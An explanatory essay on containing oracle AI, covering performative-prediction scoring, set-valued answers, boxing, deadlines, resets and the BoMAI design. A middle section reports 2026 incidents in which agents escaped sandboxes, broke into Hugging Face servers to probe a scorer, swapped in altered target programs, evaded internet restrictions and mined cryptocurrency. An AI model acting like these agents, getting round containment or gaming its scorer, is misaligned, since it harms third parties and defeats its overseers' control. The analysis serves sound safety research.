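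### Taking away the reward for certainty

Boeken and colleagues propose a score that doesn't reward forecasters for making an event more predictable. The scorer estimates how uncertain the event was, subtracts that part of the error, and judges the oracle only on how far its forecast was from the true probability. In the bank example, forecasts of 2% and 99% would then score the same. Estimating the uncertainty requires at least two outcomes that occurred under the same forecast. This is reasonable for daily traffic, but a bank may fail before a second outcome can be observed.

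Forecasts conditional on people's reactions avoid part of the problem. The oracle might give the chance that the bank fails if a tenth of depositors withdraw their money, and the chance if half of them do. Its announcement can't change these numbers if it affects the bank only through withdrawals. But the oracle may still gain by influencing which condition comes about. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict and falsely announces a bad jam there. Everyone takes the more predictable Route B, the forecaster scores well on Route B, and nobody checks the claim about Route A. Boeken and colleagues prove that in general no ordinary score can rule out this kind of steering.

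Hudson instead has two predictors compete. Each forecasts the results of every available action and is scored on its own accuracy minus the other's. Making the world more predictable would raise both predictors' accuracy equally, so neither gains by doing it. Hudson proves that in equilibrium both predictors report honestly on the action the decision-maker would most prefer, and the decision-maker takes it. The main proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, training on this objective also removed manipulative behaviour that a predictor had already learned.

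### Answering with a set of probabilities

If the bank's oracle is not rewarded for certainty, it has no reason to prefer publishing 99% to publishing 2%, or the reverse. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) argues that the real danger lies in this choice, because a capable system with several self-consistent answers could learn to pick the one that leads to an outcome it favours. He doesn't try to stop forecasts from affecting events, since people consult oracles in order to act on the answers. He also rejects asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, since whoever asks is going to read it. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that leaves the oracle no choice.

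The rule can't simply require that the actual chance fall inside the announced set. A set containing only 2% would pass, as would a set containing only 99%, so the oracle would still have a choice. The full range from 0 to 100% would pass too, and tell nobody anything. Heitzig starts from the fact that a reader who receives a set may narrow it down and act on just a part of it. He requires the set $C$ to contain exactly the chances that could result from readers doing this:

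$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

Here $f(C')$ is the chance of the event if the oracle announces the set $C'$. The answer is then true however people read it, and each probability it includes is one that some reading would produce. More than one set may satisfy the equation, but there is always a smallest, which lies inside all the others, and the oracle has to report that one. Its existence follows from a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski, which applies because enlarging a set can only add to the possible reactions to its parts.

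A program can build this set in steps. It starts with the chance of the event if the oracle declines to answer, adds the chance that would result from announcing that number, then adds the chances that would result from announcing each subset of the set so far, and so on. Reaching the exact set may take infinitely many steps, but Heitzig shows that a finite version can approximate convex answers, such as ranges, to any desired accuracy. If people's reactions don't affect the event, the set contains only a single ordinary forecast.

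For a yes-or-no question, Heitzig suggests restricting the answer to a range, which gives a simple result under two conditions. The first is that a higher single forecast never lowers the chance of the event and that reactions vary continuously. The second is that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the span of reactions to the individual numbers in it. One end of the range is then the chance of the event if the oracle says nothing. The other end is the self-consistent forecast that a reader would reach by starting from that chance and repeatedly updating on the reaction. If the bank has a 20% chance of a run when the newspaper prints no forecast, the oracle reports "2% to 20%". If that chance is 60%, it reports "60% to 99%". In both cases, the answer doesn't depend on which of the self-consistent forecasts would earn a better score.

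The answer "2% to 20%" omits 99%, a forecast that would also come true. Heitzig considers this correct, because someone who starts from 20% won't reach 99%. A central banker might disagree, since a rival newspaper could print a gloomier forecast tomorrow. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-consistent forecast, but for the bank it would give "2% to 99%", which is almost useless. He leaves open which version is better.

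Readers may also dislike vague answers, and this can break the second condition. In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks about her startup's chance of success, and wide ranges unsettle her and her investors. If the answer doesn't have to be a range, the smallest set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered single values up to 40%, but omits the self-consistent forecasts of 80% and 90%.

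A larger difficulty is that the oracle has to estimate $f$, including what would happen after announcements that nobody will ever make, yet it can observe an outcome only for the announcement it does make. Small errors in these estimates can greatly change the answer. If the bank's chance of a run without a forecast is close to 50%, an estimate of 49% produces the answer "2% to 49%", and an estimate of 51% produces "51% to 99%". A system that preferred one of these futures could obtain it by shifting its estimate by two percentage points, even though the rule itself leaves no choice.

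Heitzig's answer is to have one program estimate $f$, scored only on accuracy, while a separate, fixed search selects the set. The result of that search never feeds back into training. This requires being able to train a predictor without regard to the consequences of its predictions. The rule for selecting the set also does not limit how the predictor gets its estimates. If the predictor chooses actions by their expected effect on accuracy, it has as much reason to acquire more computers as an oracle that reports a single number.

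## AI agents that went outside their tests in 2026

The proof-seeking machine and the bank's oracle are imaginary, but in July 2026, real AI systems with hard problems to solve broke out of the computers where OpenAI was testing them and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were agents, meaning language models that can run commands and use software as well as write text. OpenAI had trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. Although they weren't oracles, each had a problem to solve and a score to earn, so the incident is some evidence about whether systems in that position seek outside help.

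OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and the records of their work.

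### A test with unsolvable tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves it got in. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended it to have no contact with the internet or other agents.

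Some tasks had no solution because the weakness was real but gave no access to the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the programs, according to METR. There were 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

On 8 July, an agent with an unsolvable task left a message in a software service that all the sandboxes shared, asking for ideas. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found this message board. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

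OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. Those figures imply that an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents mostly went outside the test when they could not solve the task they were given.

### Checking an answer they already had

Within hours of the first messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. The agents still spent days trying to understand or deceive the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that this did not improve their scores.

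METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs there. METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
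| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more, and describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding answers online.

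These numbers are less certain than the count of servers. METR had no time to check the classifications carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced its choice. Still, both reports describe systems acting on the outside world to get an answer or to make sure that one would count. The ministry's harvest forecaster would do much the same if it already had its figure and broke into the statistics office to find out how officials would weigh the grain.

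Other agents built altered versions of many of the target programs, in which the specified weakness did give access to the flag, and tried to substitute them for the originals. METR never saw this succeed. An oracle AI would be taking the same kind of shortcut if it burned a wheat crop so that it could correctly forecast a harvest of zero.

Computing power played a smaller part. The message board let agents pool the computing power of runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also took over a cloud computer that someone else was renting, but METR describes them using it mainly to reach the internet and prepare the attack. This fits the test, since more computing power could not solve a task with no solution, but information about the scorer might still have earned a pass. To get that information, some agents left small programs running that would report to the message board what the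 scorer did after the agents submitted their answers.

The agent that came up with this idea decided not to use it. It was more than 90% confident in the flag it already had. It estimated that another experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a 20% risk of spoiling its result, so it deleted its program minutes before submitting. Unlike Bostrom's machine, which rechecks endlessly, the agent stopped because it saw a downside to checking.

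### Working for the other agents

The agents shared discoveries on the message board that were no use for their own tasks, and some gave up their own chances so that the others could learn something. For example, several volunteered to disable the program they were supposed to break into, to test whether one of the altered versions would replace it. If none did, the volunteer would almost certainly fail its task. METR didn't notice any agents taking what they could from the board and contributing little, as agents that cared only about their own scores would have done.

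Some of these agents had little to lose. One with a large budget remaining reasoned that its prospects might already be near zero, which would make the sacrifice rational. But OpenAI had also trained its models to divide work among several agents using an approved tool, and it believes this habit carried over to settings without the tool. This explanation differs from the resource argument, in which a system compares actions by their expected effect on its score.

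Many of the agents' efforts could be useful only after their own runs had ended. The programs that reported on the scorer are one example. In another, the agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. OpenAI had limited how much each agent could spend on a problem, but not how much the group could spend. Efforts that are useful only after a run ends are also a difficulty for any design that relies on a system having no interest in what happens after its run.

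The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that identified the activity as malicious and stayed out, and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But more than 90% of the 533 agents METR counted as active on the board during this period joined in. In about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of an agent trying to.

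Like the Riemann machine, the agent apparently did not aim to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while mapping what it could do.

### Training that rewarded reaching outside

OpenAI traced similar behaviour back to May, in training tasks that had nothing to do with security, which suggests that the test's focus on hacking doesn't fully explain what happened. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open, and it tried to break through to the internet to get them. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file of protein data and left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it.

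Training sometimes rewarded agents for going outside their tests. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. Another had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time there and also received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

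The July agents may therefore have looked for outside access out of habit, not because they had worked out that it would help. They may have learned the habit in training because their score depended only on results. An oracle could learn such a habit without being able to plan far ahead, so even a fairly limited one could have it. Developers who notice the habit might be able to train it away, but a system that can work out the advantage of more resources may rediscover that advantage whenever circumstances change.

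### An agent with a question to answer

The case closest to an oracle AI happened on 20 September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes it using OpenAI's own report. An agent in training had to answer a question about a person who had published a blog post, working from biographical clues. OpenAI had given it a search tool and a stored copy of the web, and did not intend it to have access to the live internet.

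The search tool returned unrelated results. The agent guessed which benchmark the question came from, found a copy of that benchmark in the stored web pages and searched it for the answer. When this also failed, it found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used it to contact a public chatbot run by another company. It first tested the connection by asking for the capital of France. After the chatbot answered correctly, the agent sent it 18 more questions. Fourteen included clues from the task, and the other four asked how to search the web or get wider access to it.

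Those four questions are a small example of an AI pursuing an instrumental goal. The agent was trying to identify a blogger, and more internet access would have helped. Nobody had given it a hacking task, and the reward in its training already penalized getting around the restrictions. The penalty may still have helped, since penalties work by making a behaviour rarer in later attempts and may never remove it entirely. OpenAI stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any other use of them with tools.

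In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol also took actions that the institute considered unsanctioned. OpenAI reports that the model, while trying to complete the exercise, registered accounts with outside internet services and used a login credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public view.

### Computing power used to mine cryptocurrency

A clearer case of an agent taking computing power comes from the training of ROME, a model for programming tasks. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall first alerted the developers to suspicious traffic from their training servers, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining. They suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but when they checked the alerts against their training records, the times matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The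 agent had diverted some of the processors provided for its training to mining, and in another instance had opened a connection that allowed access from outside.

*Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools, which may claim too much. Mining was not part of the tasks or needed for them, and it took computing power away from the agent's assigned work. The Riemann machine, by contrast, takes over computers because they bring it closer to a proof. An agent could in principle mine coins to buy more processors later, but this one could also have been trying out commands that had no bearing on its score. The episode shows that an agent in training can take computing power without permission, but it is weaker evidence that agents do so to answer better.

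### Changing the agents' budget and instructions

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give the same model the same question on identical machines, each with access to an extra server that the model was forbidden to use. Using the server would improve the answer in half of the runs and make no difference in the rest. A system seeking better answers would use the server mainly when it helped, while one with a general tendency to acquire resources would use it in both cases. The incidents of 2026 can't provide this comparison because they weren't set up as experiments. METR also couldn't rerun the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack.

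OpenAI did make two narrower comparisons. The first was of reasoning effort, roughly the amount of text a model may write while working on a problem. OpenAI had given the ExploitGym agents a range of allowances, some far larger than its products offer. Larger allowances led to more side effects, as agents that had them were more likely to end up on the message board. They may have had more time to stumble on it, but OpenAI also found that agents increasingly turned to less legitimate methods the longer they worked.

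For the second comparison, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's surrounding software and standing instructions, so the behaviour isn't an unavoidable result of giving a capable model a hard problem. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and it changed the software and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when tens of thousands of agents are running. One hundredth of 700 is seven, and in July a single agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

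### Security failure or early warning

One can read these incidents as failures of security and test design. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the many signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, a team at the company noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decided to let continue. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. The company believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

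On this reading, the remedies are familiar, such as removing unsolvable tasks, closing the gaps and penalizing agents that cheat. Researchers have long known about reward hacking, in which systems exploit flaws in how people score them. OpenAI recalls an older program that learned to steer a boat in circles, collecting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". A reader commenting on a copy of Cotra's post wondered whether the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and whether communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that.

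The reader's simpler explanation is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted: a machine pursuing a badly specified goal by whatever means were available. That is a specification failure combined with a security failure, so people who hold either view can agree about what went wrong in July. They disagree about whether developers can keep fixing such failures as fast as more capable agents find new ones.

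The September incident is a little discouraging on that point, because it came less than a month after OpenAI published its plans for stricter controls, and its safety case for the run had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. However, the agent reached only a chatbot, and the monitoring raised an alert. Even the July attack was tiny compared with turning a planet into computronium. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, and nothing in the records suggests they would have kept acquiring computers indefinitely.

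The agents could also run commands, which an oracle that only prints text cannot do. But developers add tools because they produce better answers, and the September agent had a search engine because it needed one to answer its question. The July sandboxes had a shared service for installing software because some legitimate work required it, and the agents got out mainly through that service.

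## A sealed computer with a time limit

*Thinking inside the box*, the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, proposes putting an oracle on isolated hardware, with no shared service like the one that let the July agents out. It adds three measures that deal with time. The oracle has a fixed period in which to answer, and then it shuts down. Its makers reset it after each answer. Its objective also discounts the future steeply, so that a good score soon is worth more than a slightly better score later. (The paper also considers limits on what the oracle may print, which are meant to make persuasion harder.)

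### Walls, deadlines and resets

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong imagines the box as a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, with inert gas or a vacuum inside and a concrete bunker around it. A guard can set off explosives packed around the cage. The oracle has no robot arms or other manipulators, and ideally controls nothing with moving parts, because it might use them to start manufacturing things.

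This isolation stops an oracle from acquiring more computers or changing whatever the question is about. The ministry's harvest oracle can't rent another server or burn the crop, even if that would improve its score. The only side effects left are the machine's direct physical ones, such as waste heat. Armstrong prefers simple barriers to ingenious ones, since engineers understand what a wall does and it has no software to subvert. He thinks every oracle should have physical containment, but concedes that it isn't enough because the oracle can still persuade people.

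No one can see what a sealed oracle would do with a chance to get around its restrictions, so Armstrong considers giving it one on purpose by leaving extra resources, or even the answer to the question, somewhere it has been ordered not to go. He thinks this test is important during early development but almost useless on a superintelligence, which would recognize such an obvious trap.

A deadline rules out slow projects. Nobody can build a power station in an hour, so an oracle with an hour to answer has no use for a plan that requires building one. The deadline also forces Bostrom's endlessly rechecking machine to stop, even if some doubt remains. But more hardware would still help, because an oracle can do far more computing in an hour with a thousand servers than with one. If the oracle could quickly reach other people's machines, the deadline would do little to discourage it from using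 them.

A deadline also limits when the oracle can act, but not which later outcomes can influence its choices. The ministry scores its oracle after the harvest, months after the shutdown. During its hour, an oracle that picks actions by their expected score would therefore favour any available action that made the harvest easier to forecast, even though it will be off when the harvest comes in.

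Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested resetting the oracle, either by erasing its record of past questions or by restoring it to an earlier state. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom claim that this stops a naively scored oracle from using later answers to gain computing power for an earlier question. Suppose that on Monday someone asks an oracle to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it runs out of time. Its objective rewards it for every question it ever answers correctly, so it still gains from finding a proof. On Tuesday a ministry asks which computers it should buy. The oracle could recommend an enormous machine, which the ministry would install for it, and then use the machine to continue working on the proof. Sealing the computer doesn't prevent this, because the oracle gets the hardware by answering a question. If its makers reset it on Monday night, then on Tuesday the oracle has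 no record of the proof and nothing to gain from finishing it.

Armstrong says only that resets prevent "certain types of long term plans". They work well if the oracle's objective covers only the current question. If the objective is that somebody should eventually prove the hypothesis, the oracle has the same goal after each reset, so it has a reason to leave things in a better state for the next run. A reset also erases only what is inside the machine, so it wouldn't have removed the notes that the July agents left for one another.

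Resetting the oracle between questions doesn't constrain it while it works on one. Until it prints its answer, it has one objective and one memory, so the argument about the Riemann machine applies in full. Without a deadline, that run could last a century. Resets therefore need a deadline to keep each run short, and both need a sealed computer to keep the oracle from taking resources it could otherwise reach in that time.

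### What a steep discount does

A discount makes the oracle itself prefer quick answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score loses half its value for every hour the oracle takes. A score $S$ that arrives after $t$ hours is then worth

$$S \times 2^{-t}.$$

In the earlier example of an oracle with free energy, the tenth tenfold increase in energy raised the expected score from about 0.9998 to about 0.9999. With the discount, the oracle would wait only about half a second for that improvement. Even for the first increase, from 0.90 to 0.95, it would wait less than five minutes, which is too little time to build a power station.

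However, the discount penalizes delay but not the use of resources. If the ministry's server needs an hour to find an answer, the answer keeps half its value. If sixty servers can share the work and find the same answer in a minute, it keeps nearly 99%. A steep discount weakens the incentive to build new computers but strengthens the incentive to take over existing ones. The discount helps only if something else prevents the AI from accessing those computers.

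Armstrong offers the discount, a change to the oracle's objective, as a way to stop it from planning too far ahead. He thinks designing an objective that is safe by itself would be nearly as hard for an oracle as for an AI that acts freely. Realistically, he hopes only that parts of that work could serve as extra precautions.

### Defining the box and the clock

A wall and a power switch work whether or not the oracle understands them. But designers may also want the oracle to follow a rule such as "stay in the box and answer within ten minutes", so that it doesn't look for ways around the wall. Armstrong thinks the biggest challenge in writing such rules is defining space and time.

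The program needs a definition of "the oracle" that covers the machine in the bunker, any exact or slightly altered copy of its code, any different program that behaves the same way, and any collection of smaller programs that together do what the oracle does. The box is easier to define, but "staying in" is harder. Waste heat must be able to leave, but the beam of a laser that the oracle builds to blast its surroundings must not, even though both are energy passing through a wall.

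These definitions also have to keep working if an oracle that is good at science discovers a better theory of physics than the one its programmers used. If it concludes that electrons or wave functions don't exist, Armstrong warns, every restriction that mentions them becomes meaningless. An engineer in 1790 might similarly have limited how much caloric a machine could release, since many scientists then believed that heat was a fluid of that name. Physicists later decided that no such fluid existed. A person would still apply the old rule to heat, but a program that followed it literally would find that the machine released no caloric, however hot it became.

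Time raises the same difficulty. A ten-minute limit doesn't constrain an oracle that can decide for itself what a minute is, and a discount of one half per hour doesn't work if the oracle can redefine an hour. Armstrong adds that many human concepts depend on durations without our noticing. For example, a system might accept that it is not a crime to painlessly kill someone, for the sake of some other good, if they would die a microsecond later anyway. That principle sounds reasonable, but a system that redefined a thousand years as a moment could use it to justify killing anyone.

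Designers could instead train the oracle to recognize time from a ticking clock and to learn about its location from experience. Armstrong thinks concepts learned this way would be more robust to changes in physics, because they depend less on exact definitions. But nobody could be sure which concept the oracle had learned, or that it would mean the same thing after training.

### A room that locks during each episode

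Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter turned the sealed computer with a time limit into a mathematical design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), which they presented at the AAAI conference on AI in 2020. Their system measures time by counting the messages it exchanges with a person, and its box is an actual room, so they don't have to define a minute or a wall in the system's own terms.

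They call the system BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is a reinforcement learner whose only actions are short texts on a screen. A human operator sits in the room with it, reads each text, and types a reply along with a reward between 0 and 1. After a fixed number $m$ of these exchanges, the episode is over. BoMAI chooses its texts to maximize the expected total reward for that episode alone:

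$$E[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m].$$

The sum includes every reward in the current episode at full value and no rewards from later episodes. A discount would instead reduce the value of future rewards gradually.

The room has one door, which stays locked during the episode. The operator can press a button to leave early, but the episode then finishes automatically before the door opens, with a reward of zero for every remaining exchange. A time limit ensures that no episode lasts forever. BoMAI cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all the rewards it is trying to maximize are fixed, so even taking over every computer on Earth would not increase them. Cohen and colleagues conclude that any power BoMAI does seek would lie inside the box.

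The room has to contain information as well as hardware, including any information the operator could send out. Cohen and colleagues sketch a design in which the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by layers of near-vacuum, concrete, near-vacuum again, and concrete inside a Faraday cage. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room, including the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider this a much smaller occupational risk than a coal miner's or an astronaut's, and think a nation or a large company could afford the room. They also consider signals carried by neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, but dismiss them because a typical person blocks only about one every few years.

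### Learning that the outside doesn't matter

The locked door makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe this. It begins with no knowledge of the room. It considers a very large set of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards from the texts BoMAI prints. It gives each model a starting weight, updates the weights with Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and plans each episode using the model that is then most probable.

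To learn safely, BoMAI sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, who chooses the texts. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that its chance of calling on the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

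But two models can fit all the evidence and still differ on whether the reward is the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. If BoMAI believed it was the number in memory, events after the operator left could still seem to change its reward, and it would have a reason to influence them. Ordinary experience would not correct this belief, because the two numbers are the same unless someone alters the memory.

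Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalizing memory. Each world-model runs in two phases. While it predicts what happens during an episode, it may use only a limited number of memory cells, $\ell$. Between episodes, its memory is unlimited. Its starting weight is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell},$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, each extra cell makes a model ten times less probable at the start.

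Since nothing can leave the room during an episode, an accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, then use its unlimited memory to compute what has changed. A model in which outside events affect the reward has to track those events while it is still predicting the episode's rewards. Cohen and colleagues assume that this tracking takes extra memory cells. If so, with a small enough $\beta$, BoMAI should come to prefer models in which the outside world can't affect its reward.

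### What the theorem guarantees

A model is benign, in the paper's terminology, if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode have caused. The theorem states that, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P[\text{from some episode on, every model used is benign}] = 1.$$

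The proof starts from an earlier result that BoMAI's chosen model becomes accurate about the consequences of its own behaviour. Cohen and colleagues then show that, with a severe enough penalty, this model probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. If the starting weights favour the perfectly accurate model by a thousand to one over all the models that use more memory combined, the chance that BoMAI keeps choosing models that use more memory is less than one in a thousand. Finally, the proof uses the Space Requirements Assumption, that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the perfectly accurate one. A sufficiently accurate model that uses no more memory than that must therefore be benign.

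A severe penalty also reduces the starting weight of the perfectly accurate model, because that model needs some memory too. The lower weight weakens the proven limit on how often BoMAI will need its mentor.

The guarantee holds only eventually, at no specified time. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They say BoMAI should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn this simple fact long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for that world. They admit that some readers will see this as hand-waving. The argument is fairly plausible, but it means that the system's safety in early episodes depends on the room and on luck with the order in which BoMAI learns things.

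Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, a simple but impractical method for playing games perfectly that came long before strong game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. They hope designers of practical systems can use the locked episodes and the memory penalty. The theorem wouldn't automatically apply to such a system, because a practical learner might never consider an accurate model of its situation.

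### Does a model of the outside world need more memory?

The assumption about memory seems almost obvious, since a map of a house and its street needs more paper than a map of the house alone. The 2019 version measured memory only by the cells on a tape. A program can also store information in its internal states, so a model might have included events outside the room without using more cells. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) closes this gap by counting each doubling of the number of internal states as one more cell.

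Another gap is harder to close. The map comparison assumes that both maps show the house in equal detail. The theorem's assumption instead compares a perfectly accurate model, which has to predict the room correctly whatever BoMAI prints, with models that only need to be accurate about what BoMAI actually does. A model of the second kind could save memory by ignoring how the operator would respond to texts that BoMAI never prints, and use that memory for a crude picture of the outside world. The informal argument doesn't show that such a model would need more memory than the perfectly accurate one.

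Cohen and colleagues made a rough empirical check, using programs from a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple games and simulated robots. For each of ten environments, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median. They compared the width of its largest hidden layer, as a stand-in for memory, with the number of variables that describe the environment:

| Environment | Variables | Network width |
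|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Width generally rises with the number of variables, as expected under the assumption. But the two walking robots in the last rows have the same number of variables, and one network is four times as wide as the other, so the difficulty of the task matters too. The programmers wanted good scores and had no particular reason to minimize memory use. Several of the programs also use methods that learn which moves lead to high scores without modelling the environment.

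Cohen and colleagues say they mainly want to show that researchers can test the assumption, not to settle the matter. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be much more like comparing a room with the world around it. A good test would also need networks deliberately made as small as possible.

### Scoring an answer before the door opens

The operator can't score a forecast for accuracy in the usual way, because they have to type the reward before leaving the sealed room, when the wheat may still be months from harvest. BoMAI therefore has no reason to burn the crop to make a forecast come true. However, its reward depends on convincing the operator, so it has no direct reason to be right.

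Cohen and colleagues regard a merely convincing answer as a failure people can recover from. If it turns out to be wrong, the operators learn something and can ask in the next episode for the best case against a new proposal. Cohen and colleagues are more concerned that BoMAI might threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They still don't consider this extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can affect the outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

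The 2021 paper proposes two variants that aim for correct answers. One adapts debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018. Ordinarily, either system might gain by seizing enough power to settle the debate in its favour. Cohen and colleagues would put both systems in the sealed room and make both lose if the door opens early. The operator would still judge arguments, but each system would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

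The other variant again uses something like an accuracy score. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters an estimate of the probability that it will happen. The system also sees a log of which of the earlier events happened. Its objective is the logarithmic score of the *operator's* probability, so it does best by making the operator a better forecaster.

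This could restore the incentive to interfere with the harvest, so Cohen and colleagues have the system predict the rest of the log as a sequence that its own actions don't influence. Under that assumption, the system gains nothing by making an event come true. The sealed room is still necessary, because without it the system could score better by taking power and replacing the operator with someone or something that forecasts better.

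### People inside the box

Containment protects whatever is outside the box. If an oracle harms someone in the course of its computing, the wall doesn't help.

The oracle might need only a rough statistical model to predict how the bank's depositors will react. But a very powerful system might get more accurate results by simulating individual depositors, perhaps in such detail that the simulations are conscious. Thousands of simulated people would then feel real panic in each simulated bank run. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this kind of harm mind crime. He imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology and destroys them when they are no longer useful.

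This is a side effect of computing the answer, since the people in the computer are part of the world too. The measures that protect everyone else do little to protect them and may make their situation worse. The sealed computer hides them, because only the answer comes out. Resetting the oracle after each answer kills them, which harms them if they have an interest in staying alive. BoMAI is an extreme case, since a simulation of the entire world in full detail would include its eight billion inhabitants.

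Philosophers disagree about whether a simulated person could be conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living brain needn't worry about this. Designers who are unsure could let the oracle run only programs that pass a test for not being people. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that such a test could wrongly reject many harmless programs, as long as it never approved one that was a person. But the rejected programs might include those that forecast human behaviour best, so an oracle scored on accuracy might do better without the test. A smaller computer would at least limit how many people the oracle could simulate in such detail.

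## An oracle with a limited budget for thinking

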